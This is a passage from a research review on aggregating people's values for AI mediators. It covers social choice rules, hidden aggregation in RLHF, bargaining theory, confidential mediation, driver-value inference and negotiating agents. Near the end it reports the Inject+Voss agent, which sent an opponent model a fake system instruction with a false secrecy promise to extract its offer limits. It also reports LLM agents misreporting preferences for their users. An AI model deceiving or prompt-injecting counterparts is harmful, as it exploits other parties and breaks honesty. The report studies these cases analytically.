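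The rule depends heavily on what happens without a deal. Suppose Clara could move to another flat worth 3.5 points to her. She would then refuse X, and would gain 1.5 from Y and 0.5 from Z. The products become 5 × 5 × 1.5 = 37.5 for Y and 9 × 6 × 0.5 = 27 for Z, so the rule now selects Y, which is better for her. Giving more to people who have somewhere else to go realistically predicts how bargaining works, but it is a questionable principle for a household.

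### A consensus on values

All these rules choose between options. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) instead combines people's value systems. A person's value system consists of how strongly they prefer each value to the others and how they judge particular actions in light of each value.

The method looks for the consensus that is closest to everyone's views, and a parameter p sets what counts as close. For a single number, such as the points people put on quiet, the consensus is the r that minimises the sum of wᵢ × |rᵢ − r|ᵖ, where rᵢ is person i's number and wᵢ is their influence. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara put 60, 10 and 20 points on quiet and have equal influence. When p is 1, the consensus is 20, the middle number. When p is 2, it is 30, the average. As p grows without limit, only the largest disagreement counts, and the consensus approaches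 35, halfway between Ana's and Ben's numbers.

Lera-Leri and colleagues describe p = 1 as utilitarian because it stays close to the majority, and infinite p as egalitarian because it protects whoever is furthest from the consensus. They tried the method on survey data from 34 European countries, treating each country as one stakeholder. A country's weight on religiosity was the share of its people who called religion important in their lives, and the remainder went to a value the researchers labelled permissiveness. Religiosity weights ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

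With equal influence, the consensus weight was 0.504 at p = 1 and 0.58 at infinite p. The second figure is exactly halfway between Czechia and Georgia, so the other 32 countries had no effect on it. This is why, as Liscio and colleagues warn, a single misreport can shift an egalitarian consensus a long way. When the researchers made influence proportional to population, the p = 1 consensus fell to 0.444, which gave permissiveness the greater weight. The egalitarian figure stayed at 0.58, because influence drops out of the formula at infinite p.

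It is also hard to say in general which values of p are egalitarian. When influence was set by population, a p of 2.5 put the judgements of actions closer to the egalitarian consensus but the weights on values slightly closer to the utilitarian one. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore recommend plotting these distances before choosing p.

Combining values before looking at the options can lose useful information. Averaging Ana's and Ben's original weights gives 35 for quiet, 35 for guests and 30 for chores. A mediator that kept only this average would treat Ana and Ben as having identical priorities and miss the trade that gained them 50 points.

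A single consensus may also represent nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets people form groups and finds a consensus for each. Everyone has a limit on how far the group's values may move from their own. The method repeatedly adjusts each person's values towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling them back towards their original values. It breaks a link when two people's values are further apart than either will accept.

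The researchers applied this to the value systems of the 876 people who gave reasons in the Dutch energy consultation. With the tightest limits, the method produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, the plan to make the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another.

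People's values were generally closer to their group's consensus than to the single consensus produced by Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This is largely expected when people are divided into similar groups, since a person alone in a group agrees with it perfectly. The researchers also set the limits themselves, based on the distances between participants' values, so we don't know what participants would have accepted. And grouping people helps only if each group can have its own policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality, but three flatmates who share a kitchen would still need one policy for it.

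### Aggregation hidden in preference learning

Developers often combine people's preferences without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well on that model. Many people make the comparisons, but the usual reward model gives each answer one score, as if one person had made them all.

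Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to using the Borda rule if data is unlimited and every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. Under those conditions, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers ranks the options by how often each wins, averaged over all its opponents. If Ana, Ben and Clara's answers went into one model, X would win two thirds of its comparisons, Z half and Y a third. A system trained on these scores would aim for X and leave Clara with one point, although nobody had decided to sacrifice her interests.

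Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so a chatbot trained on users' comparisons of answers learns to mention it less. If 80% of users each lose 1 point when it comes up and the other 20% each gain 50, mentioning it gains users 9.2 points on average but loses 80% of the comparisons. This happens because comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but little or nothing about how much it matters to them. If users had instead given honest scores on a common scale, ordinary regression would have recovered the average utility.

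The proof covers any influence on people's answers that is missing from the model's data, such as who is answering or which instructions they received. The researchers call this hidden context. Their remedy is a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected where the two goals conflicted without data on which rater had which instructions. A mediator could use a wide range as a warning that people disagree, although the range alone wouldn't show who disagrees with whom.

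*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains some collective decision rule. The survey also relays Dai and Fleisig's caution that results about voting carry over imperfectly to chatbots. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast number of answers, and the data change as the model does.

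### How much utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how badly such training can serve the average user. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility could be as low as half the best achievable.

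Their model gives each user their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and has all users make noisy choices with the same β. Suppose β is 5 and there are two possible answers. A quarter of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from B. The rest get 0.2 from B and nothing from A. A has the higher average utility, 0.25 compared with 0.15. The first group picks A 99% of the time in the model, and however much they cared, they couldn't pick it more than 100% of the time. The others pick B 73% of the time. Overall, A wins only 45% of comparisons, so a system trained on those comparisons favours B.

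The same 45% would appear if every user preferred B by 0.04, and in that case B would be the right choice. When each user answers only one question, the two populations produce the same data. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method therefore has a distortion of at least about β/2. At a β of 5 their exact bound is 2.53, so any method would deliver less than 40% of the best average utility for some populations.

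Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback is based on a game in which two players each name an option, and the winner's payoff is the margin by which their option wins in the comparisons. The method adopts the mixture of options that neither player could improve on. This is a Nash equilibrium, which is unrelated to the Nash product. If one option beats all the others, as X does in the flatmates' table, the method always picks it. In the cycle described earlier, it would pick each option a third of the time.

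Nash learning achieves the minimum possible distortion, about β/2, while RLHF's is at least about β. The gap widens when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they do in practice. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under that constraint, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and if the comparison pairs aren't drawn independently, β places no limit on it.

These are worst cases over possible populations, so they don't show how much utility any actual chatbot loses. They also measure success by average utility, so a method with no distortion would still choose X, which has the highest average.

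### One assistant for several people

The assistance game in the previous section had one person and one robot. In 2020 Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extended it to several people, whom they called principals because the robot acts on their behalf. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot must learn each principal's reward and serve all the principals.

In the version they analysed, people first do some work for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. For example, the flatmates might each buy some of the household's food and have a robot buy the rest. If the robot buys nearly everything, Ana may gain by buying more luxuries than she wants, so that it overestimates how much she cares about them. If people do enough of the shopping themselves, they lose more by buying things they don't want than they gain by misleading the robot, so they do best by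 buying what they like. The robot can then learn their preferences, but the designer has already decided that it should maximise the sum.

People may also have different beliefs about what will happen. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person and at least as good for everyone else, judged by each person's own beliefs. When everyone has the same beliefs, such a policy can be found by maximising a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch showed in 2017 that when beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time. After each observation, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they had given to what happened.

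Suppose Ana and Ben both want the living room on Saturday, and having it is worth 10 points to each of them. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. If they toss a coin for the room, each expects 5 points. If Ana gets the room when it rains and Ben gets it when it doesn't, each expects 8. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes four times Ben's, so the assistant gives her the room.

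Both would agree to this bet on Thursday, but together they expect 16 points from a room worth 10, so at least one of them must be too optimistic. On Saturday, one of them will have no room and may well dispute the terms. A policy like this can therefore get two people to sign an agreement without reducing their conflict.

### When no middle ground exists

Another approach looks for statements that all sides could accept, rather than trading one person's gains against another's. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) defines this idea precisely. Each stakeholder makes statements of the form "I prefer this to that". If all the statements are compatible, the middle ground is all of them. If they aren't, each statement in the middle ground must follow from what at least one stakeholder said, and must not contradict any single statement by anyone. The middle ground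 must also be consistent, include something that isn't automatically true, and be as informative as these conditions allow.

One example concerns whom a car should save in a crash. One person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another person would do the reverse, but perhaps only because of the dogs. Both might therefore still accept that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children.

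George and Ozaki prove that there may be more than one middle ground. Suppose the flatmates are looking for a new place. Ana prefers a balcony to a dishwasher and a quiet street to a short commute, and Ben has the opposite preferences. One flat has a balcony and is on a quiet street, while another has a dishwasher and a short commute. One valid middle ground includes the statement that the flat Ana prefers is better, and another includes the statement that the flat Ben prefers is better. Each statement is allowed because it is compatible with each of the other person's preferences taken separately, though not with both together. The flatmates would have to reopen their dispute to choose between the two middle grounds.

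George and Ozaki also prove that a middle ground may not exist. Suppose Ana says that a flat with only a balcony is at least as good as one with both a balcony and a dishwasher, and Ben says the same of a flat with only a dishwasher. In their model, an extra feature never makes a flat worse, so Ana's statement implies that she cares only about the balcony, and Ben's implies that he cares only about the dishwasher. Everything informative that follows from her statement contradicts his, and vice versa.

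But neither would prefer any other flat to one with both features. The definition excludes this agreement because, in the model, everyone ranks a flat with both at least as high as a flat with one, so stating it conveys no information. A mediator that searched only for shared statements would report a deadlock even though the two people have no conflict over what to rent.

### Fairness built into generated text

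A group may need a written statement instead of a choice from a list. Usually, a language model writes several drafts and one is then chosen. The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator of Tessler and colleagues, uses a vote to choose. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that this approach doesn't examine how the drafts are written, so the model can influence the outcome through the drafts it offers. They apply a fairness rule while the text is being written.

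Language models produce text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Blair and Larson prompt a separate copy of a model with each participant's opinion and use the probability that copy gives to a possible next token as a measure of how much the participant would like that token. Every possible statement then has a score for each participant, so the aggregation rules apply as they did to X, Y and Z.

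One of their methods picks a statement at random, using the probabilities that maximise the Nash product. This lottery is in what economists call the core, meaning that no subgroup could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements of its choosing, and make one of its members better off without making any worse off.

The core is a demanding standard, and in the flatmates' table Z meets it but X and Y do not. Clara is a third of the household, so she could claim a one-third chance of Y, which is worth 1.67 to her, more than the single point she gets from X. Ana and Ben together could claim a two-thirds chance of X, which is worth 6.67 to Ana and 6 to Ben, more than the 5 each gets from Y. No subgroup can improve on Z in this way. In Blair and Larson's small simulations, the Nash lottery likewise gave no group a reason to break away, while the statement with the highest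 total utility often did.

The lottery requires scoring every possible statement, which is feasible only for very short texts or texts built from larger chunks. When a group needs one statement, Blair and Larson instead use the egalitarian rule and search for the text with the highest probability under the least satisfied participant's model. The search has to look several tokens ahead, because always choosing the safest next token tends to produce vague text. A longer search can find a controversial phrase that a later qualification makes acceptable.

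They compared methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. The score measures how improbable a statement is under the model of the least satisfied participant, so lower is better. Their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine.

The comparison is biased towards Blair and Larson's method because the search optimised the same score that the test used. The original Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different language model, which they acknowledge may explain its poor result. No participants read the new statements. In a separate check on 42 people's opinions about abortion, the model's scores correlated with how people had rated statements. The correlation was stronger when the model was given more of each person's writing, but Blair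 and Larson still describe it as somewhat low. They recommend using the generated statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

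## When knowing people's values should reduce conflict

Better knowledge of what people value can prevent a conflict only if ignorance of those values was helping to cause it. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties reach or fail to reach agreements, helps identify when this is so. It also predicts that people often have good reasons to hide their values.

### Why rational parties fail to settle

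Suppose two former business partners both claim the same €1,000. Each has an even chance of winning in court, and a trial would cost each of them €200. Going to court is therefore worth 500 − 200 = €300 to each, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each more than €300. If they go to court anyway, something must have stopped them from settling.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks the same question about states. Because war is destructive, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, even if each expects to gain from the fight. He finds three reasons why rational states might still go to war.

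The parties may have private information and a reason to misstate it. If one of the business partners has a secret witness who raises her chance of winning to 80%, she won't accept less than €600. But she would have reason to claim such a witness even if she had none, so the other partner may disbelieve her and offer only half.

The parties may also be unable to commit to an agreement. A state that expects a rival to outgrow it may attack now, because nothing would stop the rival from breaking today's agreement once it was stronger. Or the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations, because parties can usually add a payment, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots.

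Inferring values is most useful when private information is causing the conflict. It can also help when the stakes look indivisible, by finding something else the losing side would accept in exchange, though some people refuse to trade certain values for anything. It does little to solve commitment problems, because two states can understand each other's aims perfectly and still fight if both can see that one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. At best, a mediator could use what it knows to propose terms that both sides will still want to keep.

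Fearon deliberately leaves out bias, and leaders who start wars that others pay for. His three explanations therefore don't cover every dispute.

### What private values cost

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, whatever bargaining procedure they use. They consider a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely each possible value is for the other. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap.

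An ideal procedure would transfer the object if and only if the buyer valued it more than the seller did. Neither side would expect to lose by taking part, and the deal would need no outside subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can do all this if both sides act in their own interest.

The proof applies to haggling, sealed offers and mediation because of a result called the revelation principle. For any procedure, an agent could ask each side for its true value and then bargain exactly as that side would have done. Neither side could gain by lying to the agent, because the agent already uses that side's best strategy. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which neither side can gain by lying, so the proof only has to show that none of these equivalents is ideal.

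Suppose a desk is worth between €0 and €100 to each side, with every value equally likely. The buyer values it more half the time, by an average of €33.33, so ideal trading would produce an average gain of €16.67. Under the best achievable procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least €25. This happens about 28% of the time, with an average gap of €50, so the average gain is €14.06, or about 84% of the ideal.

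Nearly 44% of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but those sales would have produced the smallest gains. A study that counted impasses would therefore make the problem look much worse than one that measured joint gain.

One simple procedure achieves this maximum. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, the desk sells at the average of the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite Chatterjee and Samuelson's calculation of how self-interested traders would behave. In this example, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus €25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus about €8. If the desk is worth €40 to her and €60 to him, she asks for about €52, he offers about €48, and there is no sale. If both had named their true values, the desk would have sold for €50. She asks for more than the desk is worth to her, and he offers less than it is worth to him, because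 this gets each of them a better price when a sale goes through.

The loss need not occur if ownership is more evenly divided at the start, according to a 1987 result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer cited in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023). Heirs who share a house may therefore be easier to help than a buyer and a seller.

### Misleading the mediator

A mediator that knew both values could propose €50 for the desk. Over many such sales it could recover the whole 1/6, which is about 19% more than 9/64. But it first has to learn the values. If it asks the two sides and proposes the midpoint of their answers, it recreates the procedure in which they shade their prices.

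Watching how the parties behave doesn't necessarily help. A buyer who knows that the mediator reads his browsing history can look at cheaper desks and sound lukewarm in his messages to seem less willing to pay. If the parties lose nothing by changing their behaviour, a mediator that draws inferences from it is another bargaining procedure, subject to Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. A more accurate model of how people usually behave won't remove this limit once the parties understand how the mediator uses the model.

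The limit matters less when people lose something by deceiving others. For example, a buyer may have to pass up a desk he wants in order to seem indifferent to it. The shopping robot in the previous section could learn people's tastes for the same reason. Evidence from before the dispute is also harder to distort, although using it may mean reading messages that people wrote for some other purpose.

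### False reports in groups

Groups that vote have a similar problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take everyone's ranking and pick one winner. If at least three options can win, and no single person always gets their favourite among them, then there is some situation where someone can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are, or whether voters would know enough about each other to exploit them.

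Rules based on points are vulnerable to misreporting too. In the flatmates' table, the egalitarian rule picks Y, which is worth 5 points to Ana. If she claimed Y was worth only 3, the rule would pick Z, which is worth 9 to her.

An egalitarian consensus on values has the same weakness. If Ana claimed to put 100 points on quiet instead of 60, the flatmates' consensus would move from 35 to 55, close to what she really wants. The average would move from 30 to about 43. The median would stay at 20 however much she exaggerated, because she is already above it. If everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number, nobody can gain by lying when the median is chosen. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people might rank the options in any order.

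### Strategic feedback in training

The people whose comparisons train a chatbot can also try to influence the result by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that ordinary preference training implicitly uses a Borda-like rule, which can give them a reason to do so. The survey suggests less manipulable rules, such as those that always pick any option that beats every other in a majority vote. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that even these rules can't be completely safe from manipulation.

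Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for strategyproof training methods, under which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. They show that with existing methods, one strategic person among k can be enough to produce a substantially misaligned system. But any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best policy, so a system trained by ten people might achieve only a tenth of what was possible.

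Their own algorithm uses a cautious version of the median. It is only approximately strategyproof, but if the data cover the relevant options well enough, its results approach the best possible as the numbers of people and samples grow. This makes it more promising for a chatbot with thousands of raters than for a household of three.

Another approach is to reward honest reporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a scheme intended to give truthful workers more influence or pay over time than they could get by misreporting. Such schemes have to reward honesty without observing anyone's true preferences. A scheme that did this by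 checking whether people agreed with each other could penalise someone who sincerely held an unusual view.

People may also delegate their reporting to AI agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models submit preferences to rules that match participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to whoever ranks a partner first, some agents misreported often and usually ended up with a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting honestly. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off. These agents knew everyone's preferences, which real participants rarely do, but the results suggest that an agent may lie on its user's behalf and may leave the user worse off by doing so.

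### What the other side can do with the truth

People may hide their values to get a better deal from the mediator, but also because the other side might find out. If the seller learns that the desk is worth €60 to the buyer, she can demand €59. The sale still happens and the joint gain is the same, but nearly all of it goes to her. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which whoever learns the other side's private information sets terms that the other side is barely willing to accept. Being able to prove your private information can even leave you worse off than having no way to prove it.

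Accurate inference may also show that no deal exists. If the desk is worth €70 to the seller and €60 to the buyer, learning this will end the negotiation. That counts as an impasse, but it saves them time and leaves neither worse off. The discovery is harder on people who can't walk away. Two parents who learn that no city suits them both still have to live somewhere, and they may have got on better while each thought the other might agree to move.

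### Confidential mediation

A mediator can avoid some of these problems by learning information privately and revealing only part of it. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model a dispute over something worth 1 between two sides, each of which may secretly be strong or weak. Suppose both types are equally likely and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value. Two evenly matched sides would expect 0.4 each from fighting. A strong side would expect 0.64 against a weak one, which would expect 0.16.

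An even split won't always prevent a fight, because a strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects more from fighting (0.52). A mediator needs to learn who is strong, but a weak side will claim to be strong if this gets it a better offer. Hörner and colleagues derive the best way to handle this problem. With these numbers, their formulas give the following plan.

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
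|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong side 69% of the time, and an even split 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split 43% of the time, and otherwise quits, so they fight |

The risk that the mediator will quit deters weak sides from bluffing. The occasional even split between unequal sides works because a strong side that is offered half can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. On balance it has no reason to refuse, though it would fight if it knew the opponent was weak.

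Under this plan, about 14% of disputes end in a fight. If the two sides announced their strength directly to each other, at least about 21% would end in a fight, because a weak side has more to lose by admitting its weakness to an opponent than to a mediator. Hörner and colleagues also prove that a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents fights as often as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions.

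This depends on a mediator who will quit when both sides claim to be strong. A mediator who always kept trying for peace would encourage bluffing and might do no better than direct talks. Such a commitment might be easier to keep for a program with a fixed, published rule than for a human.

However, the result may not carry over to disputes about values. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation when the private information concerned each side's cost of fighting. Unlike an opponent's strength, an opponent's cost of fighting doesn't affect what you would get from a fight. Values often resemble costs, since how much Ana likes quiet doesn't affect what Ben would get if talks broke down.

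Schottmüller considers a different kind of secrecy, in which people learn only roughly what a deal is worth to them. In the desk sale, suppose the buyer learns only whether his value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether hers is below 2/3. If both are true, they trade at 1/2. The buyer then expects the desk to be worth 2/3 to him and the seller expects it to be worth 1/3 to her, so both are happy to trade. The average gain is (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27, or 89% of the ideal, compared with 84% when both know their exact values. With four categories for each side instead of two, the gain rises to 97.5% of the ideal.

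Vaguer knowledge of their own interests helps because it leaves people less to bargain over strategically. But this works only for people who rely on the mediator to learn what they want. Citizens faced with unfamiliar energy policies might do so, though they could reasonably object to a system that deliberately kept their knowledge vague.

### Disclosure with conditions

Without a trusted mediator, each side might offer to reveal its private information only if the other side promised not to abuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how computer agents could do this. In the paper's example, a country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point, which the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore keeps them out, and the two go to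 war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that can read the other side's device before acting. Each device discloses its side's private information and carries out the agreed plan only if the other device will do its part. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices make every efficient outcome stable, provided that each side gets at least what it could secure while being punished. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply here because the parties can prove their private information instead of just reporting it.

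If each program waits to see what the other will do, neither ever acts. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a program that usually simulates the other and cooperates only if the other does, but has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. A shared random signal makes both programs cooperate unconditionally at the same moment, which ends the chain of simulations. This leaves a small chance that a dishonest opponent can take advantage. The two sides still have to agree on which of the many efficient outcomes to aim for.

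DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institution or AI system was transparent enough for their method when they wrote. The method also requires information that can't be faked, which is hard to get about values. Inspectors can count tanks, but they can't measure how much Ben enjoys having guests. An AI agent negotiating for him could let others inspect its instructions, but this would prove only what Ben had told it.

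## Simulations and driving data

A researcher who programs a simulated stakeholder chooses how much weight it gives each value, so she can check an inference about those weights against the truth. She can also run the same dispute thousands of times with and without that inference. But the simulated stakeholder accepts or refuses a deal as its program dictates, so its consent is weak evidence that a real person would agree. Recordings of real behaviour, such as driving data, show what people did, but not how they would have reacted to a system that wasn't there.

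### Inferring a driver's social value orientation

Driving research uses both kinds of evidence. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe a driver's social value orientation as an angle, φ (phi), and define her utility as

cos(φ) × her own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward.

The rewards cover things such as delay, comfort and the distance between cars. A driver at 0° is egoistic, one at 45° counts their own reward and the other driver's equally, and one at 90° counts only the other driver's. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

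Suppose a driver would lose 2 points by opening a gap and the merging driver would gain 5. At φ = 0°, her utility from opening it is −2, so she holds her speed. At 45°, it is 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 5 = 2.1, so she slows down. Her choice changes at about 22°. An observer who sees her slow down can conclude that φ is above 22°, but only if the observer has estimated the loss and gain correctly. If she was about to leave the motorway, she lost little by slowing down, so it is no sign of generosity.

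Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, using inverse reinforcement learning with the noisy-choice model. Their system predicts the path a driver would take for each candidate φ, assuming that all drivers respond as well as they can to one another. It gives more probability to values of φ whose predicted paths are closer to the real one, and updates these probabilities as the cars move.

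The researchers tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges.

| How the system predicts other drivers | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| They keep their lane and don't interact (baseline) | 1.00 |
| They interact, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| They interact, with the best fixed φ for each encounter | 0.821 |
| They interact, with φ updated from their motion | 0.753 |

Most of the 25% improvement therefore came from φ, and about 5 percentage points came from modelling the interaction at all. The errors are squared distances, so the typical distance error fell by roughly 13%.

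The estimates of φ seem to summarise what a driver is doing at the moment. In one merge, a driver's estimate is egoistic while she leaves no room, more prosocial a few seconds later as she drops back, and egoistic again when the other car is in and she closes the gap. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than the others, though presumably the same people are in both groups on different days. The estimates help to predict the next few seconds of driving, but they are weak evidence of what a driver cares about.

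Better predictions might prevent conflict, but the study tested its predictions on recorded merges, so they could not affect what happened. Schwarting and colleagues also simulated an autonomous car turning left across traffic. It waits for two egoistic cars, then turns in front of an altruistic one that slows down. The researchers chose how egoistic or altruistic each car was, and they present the case as an illustration, without counting collisions or hard braking. In a simulated merge, the estimate of φ became accurate only after the two cars had begun to get in each other's way.

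*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) pairs a controller for the merging car with a running estimate of other drivers' willingness to cooperate. In simulations based on highway recordings, all 75 attempted merges succeeded. However, the recordings cover less than an hour of traffic at one location, and a controller that failed 4% of the time, which would be disastrous on a real road, would still have about a 5% chance of 75 successes in a row.

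In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to change lanes using an estimate of whether the driver behind it in the next lane would yield. They report that it changed lanes more safely than cars trained with five standard learning methods, which collided in 15% to 21% of tests. The estimate uses φ and the cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration, so the comparison doesn't isolate φ's contribution.

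It is also doubtful that φ measures an attitude here. Wang and colleagues calculate it from how far each car moves between two moments. If a driver covers 2 metres while the car changing lanes covers 3, her φ is arctan(3/2), or 56°. If both cover the same distance, it is 45°. A driver who slows down therefore counts as more prosocial whatever her reason. The researchers found that yielding drivers had higher angles than passing drivers, but the definition almost guarantees this. The researchers had also used the angles to help decide which drivers to label as yielding. The labelled data came from just 36 encounters.

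The other cars in the simulation followed fixed traffic formulas. One formula includes a politeness setting, but it affects when those cars change lanes, not whether they let another car in. The simulation therefore had no generous or selfish drivers for the system to identify. If the system's estimate prevented collisions, it probably did so by summarising speeds and distances in a convenient form. That would be useful engineering, but it wouldn't test whether the system can infer drivers' values.

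### Modelling an opponent

Researchers who build negotiating programs call their version of value inference opponent modelling, which Baarslag and colleagues surveyed in 2016. A program may estimate the weight the other side gives each issue, the least it would accept, or its next offer. Often the program's only evidence is the other side's offers. A simple method assumes that negotiators concede last on what matters most to them. If Ben's agent keeps insisting on guests while it gives up one quiet evening after another, Ana's agent raises its estimate of his weight on guests. The method fails if Ben's agent holds out on something unimportant to him so that giving it up later looks like a real concession.

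In a simulation, one way to score the estimate is to list every possible deal and correlate the deals' estimated values to the opponent with their true values. But an estimate that scores well can still change the outcome.

Suppose Ana's agent estimates Ben's weights for quiet, guests and chores as 20, 45 and 35, when they are really 10, 60 and 30. If each issue must go entirely one way, there are eight possible deals, and the deals' estimated and true values to Ben correlate at 0.96. Suppose also that Ben will accept any deal worth at least 50 points to him, and the agent uses this threshold to choose the best deal for Ana. With Ben's true weights, it would concede only guests, which gives Ana 90 points and Ben 60. With the estimated weights, conceding guests alone would give Ben only 45 points, so the agent concedes chores as well, and Ana actually gets 60 points and Ben 90.

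The total is 150 both times, so a perfect model would have moved 30 points from Ben to Ana without any joint gain. If the agent had instead overestimated what guests were worth to Ben, it might have made an offer he refused. An opponent model usually serves one party, so a study that reports only how well that party did can't show whether the model reduced conflict.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. People and language models achieved similar totals within their own groups but used different strategies, and the language models were more conservative. A simulated party can therefore match people's average results without bargaining as they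 do, and it may respond to a mediator's proposal differently than a person would.

### Language-model negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model agents, and each agent negotiated against all the others. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations and entrants from over 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated leases and job offers, where they could concede on one issue in return for a gain on another.

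Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance, then compared the ratings with the results. Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points and raised the joint total in the leases and job offers. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents did earn fewer points than cold ones, and their joint totals were not significantly higher. So their success came from avoiding impasses, and there is little sign that they found better trades. Dominant agents earned more when they got a deal, but the joint total was smaller.

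The overall winner, NegoMate, came closest to using value inference. Its instructions had it assess the importance of each issue, its own walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value. They didn't score its guesses about the other side, and its instructions also covered pricing, strategy and protection against tricks, so we can't tell how much the guesses helped.

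Another agent, Inject+Voss, used deception to get good information about its opponents' limits, then used that information against them. As MIT Sloan describes, it sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, with a promise that the sender wouldn't see them. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its ratings from opponents were in the bottom 4%.

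It is unclear how far these findings apply to people. Opposing agents filled in the same questionnaire that human participants completed in a separate part of the competition, and the two sets of ratings correlated only moderately (0.54). In the preprint, all the agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the benefit of warmth partly reflects how that model responds to itself.

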